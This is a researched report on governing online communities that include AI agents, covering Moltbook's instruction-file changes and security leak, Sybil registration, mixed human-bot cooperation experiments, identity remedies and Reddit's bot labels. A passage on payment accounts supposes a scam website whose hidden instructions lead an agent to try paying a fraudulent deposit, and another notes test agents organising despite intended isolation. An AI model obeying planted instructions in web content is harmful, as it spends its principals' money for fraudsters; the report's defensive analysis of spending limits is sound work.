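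The company behind the site can therefore change what thousands of members do within hours by editing one file, whereas the operators of a forum for people can only ask members to change their behavior.

Schlicht left most of the moderation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which relays an NBC News interview, he said the agent looked at every new post, welcomed newcomers, made announcements, deleted spam and banned accounts without his involvement. So Moltbook was a platform in the sense used earlier, except that an AI agent did the moderators' work.

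The moderator didn't keep up with cryptocurrency promoters. Speculators had pushed up the price of a token linked to the site by more than 1,800 per cent, and many agents posted lines of code that claimed units of other tokens. Such posts made up 64.1 per cent of posts in the general community, which held 63.4 per cent of all posts on the site. The site's instructions had contributed to the general community's large share, because it was the only community named in their code examples.

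Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files and found six changes in the first weeks. They then measured activity in the seven days before and after each change, except the last, where the period after was four days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts that received a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
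| February 8 | In their first 24 hours, new agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and join one new community | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| February 25 | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
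| About March 1 | Redesigned checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour at once, while soft advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the general community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Other posts there must therefore have fallen by about 79 per cent in the same period, although the ban didn't cover them. Bulk posting on February 11 and 12 had also inflated the pre-ban figure. The change that the paper quotes was itself only an instruction telling agents "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam".

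The limits on new agents have a similar problem. After the change, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the cap of three, so the site evidently did not enforce it on everyone. Their comments fell from about 29 each to 0.4, far below the permitted 20, but comments were collapsing across the whole site at the same time.

The puzzle had no clear benefit. Cryptocurrency posts had fallen to 15.1 per cent of posts in the general community by late February, but rose to 53.1 per cent in the week after Moltbook introduced the puzzle. Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents that same day, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. To measure what a rule does, a platform could change one rule at a time, or apply each change to a random half of its members first.

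### Millions of accounts, far fewer participants

Four days after the launch, journalists reported that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. The database contained access keys for 1.5 million agents, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Anyone who took a key could post as that agent, so Moltbook might have banned an account whose owner had done nothing wrong. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every key.

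The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. Gal Nagli, who led the investigation, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts, which would be a third of the total. Nothing limited how quickly an agent could create accounts.

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented between the launch and October 6. They give this as about 12 per cent of registered agents, using the early figure of 1.5 million. By June the site claimed nearly 2.9 million, which lowers the share to about 6 per cent. Most of the active agents left quickly. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, and the weekly number then fell by more than 90 per cent.

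These numbers limit what anyone can claim about an agent society. Accounts that never post do not interact with anyone, and accounts that share an owner may not act independently. If one person runs 88 agents, a debate among them may reflect only that person's instructions, and their 88 votes for one post may be a Sybil attack.

Zerhoudi and colleagues dispute that it was common for one person to run many agents, at least among the accounts they could trace. They matched agent profiles to 106,916 X accounts, almost all of which had claimed exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1 per cent of the matched accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. The match shows only that owners rarely used the same X account for several agents, not that each agent had a different owner.

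The link between agents and owners was part of what interested Meta, which confirmed on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* reported that Meta did not disclose the price and that the team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. In The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah describes "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". In June, Moltbook counted only about 207,000 of its registered agents, or 7 per cent, as verified by a person.

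Shah also said that existing users could keep their access for now, though changes might follow. The archived rule files that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied end on March 5, so they don't cover Meta's changes. By early October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

### Forum-like patterns, little conversation

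In some respects, activity on Moltbook looks like activity on a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues analysed 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments and found that a few posts and communities attract most of the attention. Interest in a post also fades with time, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But similar patterns appear in biological networks and financial markets, so they are weak evidence that agents socialise as people do. The analysis also leaves out the 0.8 per cent of posts that spam bots had flooded, and those posts held about half of the stored comments.

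Upvotes rise more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. A post with twice as many comments has, on average, about twice as many upvotes on Reddit but only about 1.7 times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power of 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes, the author's standing and contentious topics. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the checklist told agents to comment but did not make upvoting a step. That could explain why agents gave few upvotes, but not why upvotes rise more slowly with comments. A general reluctance to upvote would reduce upvotes on all posts by the same proportion, so a post with twice the comments would still have twice the upvotes.

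*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics over the two weeks after Moltbook's launch.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Share written by the most active 1% | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Inequality of activity (0 = equal, 1 = one author writes everything) | 0.84 | 0.47 |
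| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Most posts and comments by one author | 4,219 | 216 |

About 50 agents wrote nearly half of the Moltbook material. This concentration is an advantage for a moderator, but it also means that a few owners could set the tone of the whole site. Local norms may be harder to establish when a third of the members move between communities and follow the same instructions in each. However, the comparison is between a brand-new site and a mature one, and the five communities made up a large part of early Moltbook but a tiny part of Reddit.

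Agents rarely formed lasting ties. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3 per cent of interactions between agents went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found little reciprocity, along with a few prominent hubs, in 122,438 posts from the network's first days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no lasting centres of influence formed and that agents did not adapt to one another. The two papers' findings on hubs are compatible if the early hubs faded. A self-governing commons would struggle under these conditions, because favours and reputations count only when members meet again.

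### How much did people steer?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion around crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to determine from the timing of agents' posts whether people were behind them. An agent that follows the site's checklist should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classified scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

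Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. These are shares of agents, so they do not measure how many posts people steered. Li also examined six viral phenomena and found none that began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li used the 44-hour shutdown as a check. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the theory, but owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The agents that returned early therefore had attentive owners, who did not necessarily write the agents' posts.

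Irregular timing can have other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting in March, but with typical gaps of less than four minutes, which they attribute to automated scripts. Moltbook also changed its schedule on February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks, which could have made agents' timing irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for six days and then every half hour for six days would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, although it had only followed instructions.

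So the viral posts are poor evidence of spontaneous agent culture, but Li's figures do not prove that people wrote them. Human influence and agent behavior are also hard to separate, because an owner who gives an agent a prophet's personality influences every sermon it posts on schedule.

### Did agents correct one another?

Agents on Moltbook could discipline one another through downvotes and criticism, but they rarely used downvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31 per cent of 13.5 million votes, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put the usual share on Reddit at 10 to 20 per cent.

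Some agents did criticise others. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that 18.4 per cent of posts contained words typical of instructions, such as "run", "must" or "how to". These posts drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents enforcing norms without central moderation, but Moltbook had a moderator that deleted posts and banned accounts. They identified warnings by keywords such as "risky", so a comment that only discussed risk could count as a warning.

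*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that challenged agents almost never returned to the discussion, though the few that did often corrected the problem. Separate tests showed that the agents were able to write corrections, so the paper concluded that the main obstacle was how owners and the site had deployed them. Similarly, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the original poster never commented. If deployment is the obstacle, a checklist step that sends agents back to the replies they receive should produce more corrections.

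Moltbook's enforcement had a larger measured effect than criticism from members. Li found that four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, had produced 32.1 per cent of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5 per cent.

The OpenAI test agents that Törnberg describes, by contrast, organised themselves in July 2026 even though they were supposed to work in isolation. Agents may therefore organise where nobody has planned an institution, although most agents on a purpose-built forum barely spoke to one another.

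## How do mixed communities differ from agent-only ones?

Unlike Moltbook, most of the wikis, forums and code projects that agents now enter already have human members. Suppose a forum run by tenants, who use it to maintain a public guide to housing law, now has 40 human members and 40 agents. The same written rules would affect the two groups very differently.

### Differences that matter for governance

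| Difference | What it does to governance | Would lasting memory, reputation or assets shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can copy an agent cheaply, but nobody can copy a person | Rules that count members, such as quorums, become easy to manipulate | No, and a copy might inherit the original's good name |
| Agents act at all hours, while people sleep and tire | Agents can settle a matter before people see it | No |
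| Agents on one model can share its errors, while people's errors vary more | Several approvals may amount to one check | Partly, if different memories lead agents to judge differently |
| An agent may not feel a penalty, while a person loses money, standing or company | Penalties may have to reach the operator | Yes, if the agent acts to protect what it could lose |
| People can lose heart and leave, while agents stay as long as someone runs them | A rule that wears people out changes who is left to make the rules | No |
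| People have legal rights and software does not | A community can inspect or delete an agent more freely than it can investigate or expel a person | No, unless the law changes |
| People live with the results | Members with nothing at stake can outvote those who would suffer | Partly, because an agent with assets could share a financial loss |

If the forum settles each edit after 12 hours of discussion, agents can propose a change at 10 p.m. and adopt it at 10 a.m., when most human members have barely seen it. A three-day minimum would give people time to object but would also leave mistakes in the guide for longer. Agents can also help by removing spam at hours when no volunteer wants to.

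Review is weaker when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a false legal claim one time in five. Five reviewers who err independently will all miss it about once in 3,125 times, but five agents that run on one model and fail on the same claims will all miss it one time in five. A forum would therefore do well to require approval from agents running on different models, or from at least one person.

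Giving agents memory, reputations and assets would mainly make penalties more effective. An agent that remembered a suspension might avoid repeating the offence, and one with a deposit could pay for damage. But if an operator made 20 copies of a well-regarded agent, the forum would have to decide which copies kept its reputation. A deposit also could not fully compensate a tenant who lost a home after following an agent's bad advice.

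People and machines also behave differently, according to the review *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024). Machines tend to be faster, more precise, more predictable and harder to influence, while people make more errors, adapt and give in to peer pressure. Language models fit this description only loosely, partly because prompts can influence them. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), which tested only agents, prompts that stressed benefits to society led to much more cooperation in a public goods game.

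The main claim in the review by Tsvetkova and colleagues is that nobody can deduce what a mixed group will do from the behaviour of its people or its machines alone. Machines act differently from people, so they change the outcome even if nobody notices them. People also treat machines differently from other people, and machines interact with one another. People who have met machines, or merely suspect that some are present, may also treat other people differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate this view and did not search the literature systematically, so experiments with mixed groups are a better test of it.

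### Simple bots that reshape a network

Most of these experiments used scripted bots, which follow a few fixed rules and do not run on language models. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Some players could then make or break a tie with another player, knowing whether that player had just cooperated.

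In the main experiment's bot conditions, every person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some bots only played the game. Others always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change partners, which the neighbour could decline.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots present | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
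| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent comes from 128 people in eight of the 64 networks. All three kinds of offer gave people the same number of extra chances to change partners, so it mattered which ties the bots chose. Offering ties to cooperators failed because it let defectors connect to generous players. Offering to cut ties let cooperators cluster together, and they gradually earned more than defectors.

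Bots that set a good example by always cooperating, or that copied their neighbour's last move, had little effect, and cooperation fell about as much as it did without bots. By contrast, the generous programs described earlier nearly stopped a similar decline among language-model agents, although in a different game.

The offers to cut ties still worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. This suggests that a platform would not have to disguise them. But the method needs an accurate record of who defected, or it will isolate innocent members. It also needs members to keep the same names over time, as players did in the experiment but users of an open forum may not.

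Bots that imitate people may be less useful. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) asked 30 players in three colour teams to swap places in a network until each team formed a connected cluster. They modelled the agents on people who had cooperated in an earlier experiment. Human-only groups reached the maximum score in all four of their games, but half-human groups never did in nine games, and agent-only groups fell short on average. The comparison is imperfect because the human-only games came first and the agents' model came from a game with different rewards. Tsvetkova and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment in which bots that sometimes acted at random helped people coordinate by getting them out of poor arrangements.

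### How people treat members they believe are bots

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people. In their game, a helper decides whether to split some money with a beneficiary who has none. If the helper keeps everything, a punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor then sees what the helper or punisher did and decides how much money to entrust to that player. Bots could fill any role except trustor.

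People shared with 59 per cent of bot beneficiaries and 86 per cent of human ones. Punishers penalised 27 per cent of the people who refused to share with a bot, compared with 48 per cent of those who refused to share with a person. They also had less reason to punish refusals to share with a bot, because doing so raised trust in them by only 5 percentage points, compared with 21 when the refusal was to a person.

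Bots did much better as enforcers. Trust in a bot rose by 19 points when it punished selfish people, not credibly different from the 21-point rise for a human punisher. A mixed community may therefore accept bots as moderators but do little to protect them from unfair treatment. That lack of protection matters when an agent represents someone, because cheating a tenant's agent also cheats the tenant.

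Trustors seem to treat bots and humans differently partly because they are unsure what others approve of. They rewarded sharing more when they thought most people agreed that helpers should share. Under certain conditions, telling them how many people agreed tended to reduce the difference in treatment. So a forum could poll its members on how they should treat agents and publish the result, which takes far fewer resources than a system of fines.

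Interacting with a bot can affect how people later treat each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 participants in total. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a human, and then played with a new partner who really was a person.

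In the first experiment, people who thought they had met a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new person. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time would do so about 42 per cent of the time. A script that copied the participant's last move roughly tripled the odds of later cooperation compared with one that chose at random, and a script that always cooperated nearly doubled them. After a script that always defected, cooperation fell further as the rounds went on.

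By these estimates, a bot that reciprocates could leave people more cooperative than a person who acts at random. An operator might therefore do better with an agent that reciprocates than with one that always cooperates. Participants also became more willing to exploit a partner that always cooperated when they thought it was a bot. However, in the first experiment each new partner had been through the same condition, so two people who had both met bots may have reinforced each other's caution. The second experiment paired people regardless of their earlier condition. Both experiments measured the effect only in the same session, so they cannot show how months of contact would affect cooperation.

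Labeling a member as an AI may matter less in a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) put three people and one scripted bot in a ten-round public goods game and told the people that the fourth player was either a human or an AI. The group's contributions, not the label, predicted cooperation. Players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not withhold contributions from the bot without also withholding them from the people. The label could matter more on a platform that shows each member's conduct separately.

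People may also follow a crowd of bots. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), each of 1,997 people played 11 rounds against 20 scripted bots in a game that paid more for the less popular choice. The share of bots choosing to cooperate rose from 10 to 90 per cent, so a player could earn most by cooperating early and defecting later. Thirty per cent of participants did the opposite, following the majority. Telling people that the other players were bots changed their choices by only about 1 percentage point.

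Some of that 30 per cent may reflect confusion, because the researchers deliberately made the pay-off rule hard to spot and could easily have labelled someone choosing at random as herding. Still, disclosure changed little, so if 20 agents on the tenants' forum recommend the same lawyer, labelling them as agents may not stop people from treating the recommendation as popular.

### Groups with language models as members

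Scripted bots cannot argue, rephrase or adjust their tone, so results for them may not apply to current agents. In a small experiment reported in *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The label affected most measures of cooperation. But the model could respond to each participant's choices, so a participant who started out slightly less cooperative could have made the partner less cooperative too. This makes the label's effect harder to isolate than it was with Harrell and Traeger's fixed scripts.

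Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how groups of several people and several language-model agents settle on shared wording. Each group had 24 players, and the software paired them at random in each of 40 rounds. Both partners saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each wrote one sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people earned more for closer matches. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

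| Agents among 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = the same) | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | Not applicable |
| 3 | about 0.75 | Agents, though not significantly |
| 8 | 0.534 | People |
| 12 | about 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.725 | People |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, a larger minority disrupted agreement, and a large majority restored it around the agents' way of describing the figure. With three agents, the final descriptions compared the figure to familiar things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they listed shapes, such as "triangle" and "square". People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with its final description, although they had come to use similar wording.

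The agents' influence came from starting with similar descriptions and changing them less than people did. Chen and colleagues tested this with eight agents in the group. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced agreement by 9.6 per cent and increased the agents' influence over how the group saw the figure. Telling them to adapt to their partners reduced that influence without significantly changing agreement. An operator could therefore shift a group's conventions by changing one paragraph of a prompt.

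In Chen and colleagues' study, when agents made up a third of the group, each agent used the final words about one and a half times as often as each person when those words first spread. The study reports this as agents contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words, but its measure adjusts for the number of people and agents, so 50 per cent would mean equal contributions per head.

These results are not firm enough to set a limit on the number of agents. Each share of agents was tested in only one group, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. Players in a group influenced one another, so a second group with the same share of agents could behave differently. When Chen and colleagues ran the eight agents on a smaller model, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, so the disruption depended on the model as well as the number of agents. The players also had no conflicting interests, whereas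 tenants who argue about what landlords owe them may be much less willing to adopt an agent's wording.

The same message can also affect people and agents differently. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that people and agents choosing between roads went opposite ways after the same warning. Part of the study placed 240 people in 24 rooms of 20 players, with 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents in each. The rooms that needed more people tended to fill first, so differences between rooms may reflect who arrived early as well as the number of agents. A platform that sends one notice to all its members should therefore test how each kind responds.

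Mixed groups can also have benefits. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), agents scored better in mixed groups than in agent-only ones, while people scored about the same with or without agents. Both used a wider range of words in mixed groups. If the same happened on the tenants' forum, the operators could gain more from the mixture than the volunteers would.

### One person among many agents

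The app Social.AI is an extreme case of this mixture. It looks like a social network, but all of a user's followers are agents. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) asked 20 people new to the app to use it for a week and keep a diary.

Some users felt burdened by the attention. A single post could bring more replies than they could read, and answering one brought still more. Agents kept asking for updates on earlier posts, which one user said she hated because it felt like pressure. Yu and colleagues interpret this as users feeling constantly observed, even though they knew no person was watching.

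The diaries contained 13 reports of tiredness and 7 of social pressure. Users complained much more often, in 80 reports, that the agents all sounded alike, even when users had chosen followers with different personalities. The diaries also contained 24 reports of feeling supported and 17 of feeling popular. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers had recruited them, so they may differ from people who seek out such an app.

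The finding matters for communities where agents outnumber people, although Social.AI was not a community in the ordinary sense because it had no shared feed and its agents did not talk to one another. Limiting how often each agent may post would not solve the problem, since 40 agents that each reply once still produce 40 replies. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents can respond at the same time, spacing out their replies and letting users choose how many agents are active.

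### What nobody has tested

No experiment has established what share of agents changes a community. Chen and colleagues measured the share by counting players, who all spoke equally often, but forum members post at different rates. If a community has 90 people and 10 agents, and each agent posts 20 times as often as each person, the agents write 69 per cent of the posts. A limit on the number of agents could therefore miss most of their influence. A useful experiment would vary agents' share of members and their share of posts separately, with many groups in each condition.

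It is also unclear whether people withdraw from mixed communities. Participants in these experiments agreed to stay to the end, usually for pay, while members of a forum can stop visiting. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a relevant case from online auctions, where first-time bidders who lost to programs that bid at the last moment were less likely to return. Those bidders were competing for goods, so the case does not show that people would leave a discussion or a shared project. Counting posts would not settle the question either, because agents could keep a forum busy after most of the people had left.

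The last open question is whose norms prevail. The groups that Chen and colleagues studied adopted a convention for describing a picture, which did not require anyone to make a sacrifice, obey a rule or punish a friend. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, discusses a proposal that habits people acquire with conversational AI could carry over into how they treat one another, and calls for studies that follow the same people over time. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) offers a way to track how opinions spread through mixed groups, which could be a first step.

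A platform could run a stronger test by admitting agents to a random selection of its communities for a year and keeping them out of the rest. It could then compare how many people remained, who proposed new rules, and whether people followed those rules when no agents were present.

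## Who may join, and how can members tell agents from people?

A platform can keep agents out of some of its communities only if it can recognise them. A community that welcomes agents also needs to know who runs each one and whether several accounts have the same operator. An ordinary sign-up form does not show whether a new member is an agent or who operates it.

### When a new identity costs almost nothing

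A Sybil attack costs only as much as the false identities it uses. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists prices that sellers advertised on November 2, 2026. A new Reddit account cost 9.3 cents, one opened in 2022 cost 55.5 cents, and an upvote cost 2 cents. The prices do not show how long the accounts last before Reddit removes them.

Suppose accounts on the tenants' forum cost as much as new Reddit accounts. A landlord could buy 81 of them for $7.53, enough to outvote all 80 existing members. Banning accounts would achieve little at that price. If an account earns its operator 50 cents by advertising a dubious lawyer before a moderator bans it, the operator can buy a replacement for 9.3 cents and keep the other 40.7 cents. The operator has a reason to continue as long as each account earns more than its replacement costs. Moderators can remove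 that reason by banning accounts sooner, so that each earns less, or by making replacements more expensive.

Quotas fail in the same way. If the forum allows each account three posts a day, an operator who wants to post 100 times in a day needs 34 accounts, which cost $3.16.

Reputation works only if members cannot escape a bad one by opening a new account. They can when accounts are cheap, and accounts that share an operator can also praise one another. Operators can also buy established accounts. In January 2025, moderators on Reddit reported that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories. One moderator proposed that accounts should be a year old before they could use it, to "increase the $ cost of bot farming", according to PPC Land (2026). But at the prices Novaknown found, an account from 2022 costs only 46 cents more than a new one. Where registration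 is free and unlimited, as it was on Moltbook, an operator does not need to buy accounts at all.

### What each remedy proves

Communities can make identities more expensive, or tie them to someone who can answer for them. The available remedies prove quite different things.

| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier tied to an operator | Which agent acted and who runs it | Whether accounts without an identifier are people |
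| Registry | The operator met the registrar's conditions on a certain date | Whether the agent has changed since |
| Deposit | Somebody has money to lose | Who that is, and whether the agent is any good |
| Personhood credential | A real person holds the account | Who or what writes the posts |
| Visible label | Someone has declared or identified the account as automated | Whether unlabelled accounts are people |

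An agent identifier is a code attached to what an agent does. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), it can show only that some agent was involved, or it can link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. If an agent adds a false claim about eviction notices to the tenants' guide, the first kind of identifier lets readers see that an agent was involved. The second kind also lets moderators contact the operator and check the agent's other edits.

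*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. With local identifiers, one forum could ban agent 7, but moderators at a second forum would not know that their agent 12 was the same program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that OAuth tokens, the digital permits that let software act on a user's behalf, also cannot link an agent's activity across sites, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

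*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying single instances, such as one chat session, and says this is most warranted when a system makes payments or contacts people. Instance IDs would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but imposing a penalty would still require an identifier that leads to the operator. Identifiers can also be stolen, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers can use them to target particular agents and their users.

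A registry records which operator is responsible for each identifier. It can also set conditions for entry, as Wikipedia does by approving bots before they edit. But an operator could register a harmless agent and later change its model or instructions.

The forum could require a deposit without asking for anyone's name. If it took $50 from each new account and returned it after six months of good conduct, the landlord would have to deposit $4,050 for 81 accounts, while an honest newcomer would deposit $50. The landlord may still find $4,050 more easily than a tenant who is behind on the rent can find $50.

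A personhood credential lets its holder prove digitally to a website that they are a real person, without revealing any personal information. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) examines their value for distinguishing who is real online. A later study of their design, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the service the user wants to join.

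To join the tenants' forum, a tenant might first visit an issuer, which checks that she is a person, for instance by scanning her iris, and gives her a credential. Her phone would then send the forum a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The forum would learn that she holds a valid credential, but not her name. To prevent her from opening 81 accounts, the issuer must give each person only one credential, and the forum must recognise a credential it has already accepted. If the forum accepts credentials from five issuers that do not compare records, she could open five accounts.

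A visible label is the simplest way to help readers tell agents from people. It is good evidence that a machine runs the account, since few people would pretend to be a bot. A missing label is much weaker evidence that the account belongs to a person. In experiments by Makovi and colleagues, people shared less with bots than with other people, so an operator may have a reason to leave its agent unlabelled.

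### Permeability and Donnat's six gates

A community can admit an agent partially, for example by letting it read and post but not spend money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to describe such partial access. It calls a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". The sandbox's permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. A completely sealed sandbox would have no value to people. But agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise, so people have to set the limits beforehand.

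Donnat (2026), in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, divides this boundary into six gates, each of which can be open, closed or open on certain conditions. The conditions depend on how independently the agent performs eight functions:

- perception, or choosing what data to take in
- modelling, or interpreting the data
- planning
- decision-making, or resolving trade-offs
- execution, or carrying out actions
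- orchestration, or creating and directing other agents
- memory
- learning, or updating itself

| Gate | What it controls | Donnat's example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Ownership, contracts and liability | None given |
| Financial | Payments, accounts, trading and credit | An agent with high orchestration autonomy may make ordinary payments, but needs a verified human to approve credit or share dealing |
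| Digital | Platforms, data and communications | An agent with high perception and learning autonomy faces rate limits and must have its data intake logged |
| Physical | Robots, logistics and other access to the physical world | None given |
| Resources | Energy and computing power | An agent with high orchestration and learning autonomy has a fixed ceiling on computing |
| Labour | Offering services and accepting tasks | An agent with high execution and planning autonomy needs human approval for each task |

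A single autonomy score would hide important differences between agents. One agent might search the whole internet but leave a person to send every email, while another works from a fixed prompt and sends emails itself. Both could have the same score, but only the second can harass a stranger without anyone's approval.

Donnat also argues that regulators cannot assess the gates one at a time. In a hypothetical example, a firm's trading agent can trade only shares and has limits on the size of its positions. Competition leads the firm to remove the limits and allow derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. Separately, the law changes to let automated entities make binding commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept their trades directly. Each change seems reasonable, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than people can check them.

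The same example casts doubt on Donnat's claim that the other gates have nothing to apply to until the legal gate defines who counts as a participant. The trading agent starts with no legal standing but can still trade, because the firm holds all the liability. A responsible operator is therefore enough for the other gates to work.

The scheme is conceptual, and no one has tested these conditions experimentally. Donnat concedes that agents may misrepresent their setup and that checking them is an unsolved problem. An operator could also avoid the conditions on orchestration by launching ten agents under different names, so the gates need protection from Sybil attacks.

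### One agent, with and without a payment account

Suppose a tenants' association has an agent that finds damp inspectors. The agent has no payment account, so it can compare inspectors, ask for quotes and draft a booking, but the treasurer has to make every payment. A fraudulent inspector's website contains hidden instructions for agents to pay a $200 deposit immediately. The agent tries to follow them but has to ask the treasurer for the money, which gives the treasurer a chance to notice that something is wrong.

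If the same agent has an account containing $1,000, it can pay the $200 at once, and four more fraudsters before the treasurer looks at the statement. The model, its instructions and its mistake are the same in both cases. In Donnat's terms, the ability to make payments "remains latent" until the financial gate opens.

The association could also instruct the agent never to pay deposits, but an agent that has been tricked could break that instruction. A better compromise is an account that requires the treasurer's approval for payments above $50. The account also needs a daily limit, since a fraudster could ask for four payments of $50. If the agent can create five sub-agents, each with its own $1,000 account, then $5,000 is at risk. The limit should therefore apply to the combined spending of all the association's agents.

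### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit's policy is less detailed and mainly separates declared software from accounts with a person behind them. Chief executive Steve Huffman announced it on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit would label permitted bots, continue to remove harmful ones, check suspicious accounts and make it easier for users to report suspected bots.

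Reddit gives permitted bots the label [App]. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reported that the label would appear on account profiles from March 31, with a separate version for apps built on Reddit's developer platform. Developers can register their bots, and Reddit also labels automated accounts it detects. It encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and personal activity. Otherwise, a moderator who uses a script for routine work could receive the label even if they write every comment by hand.

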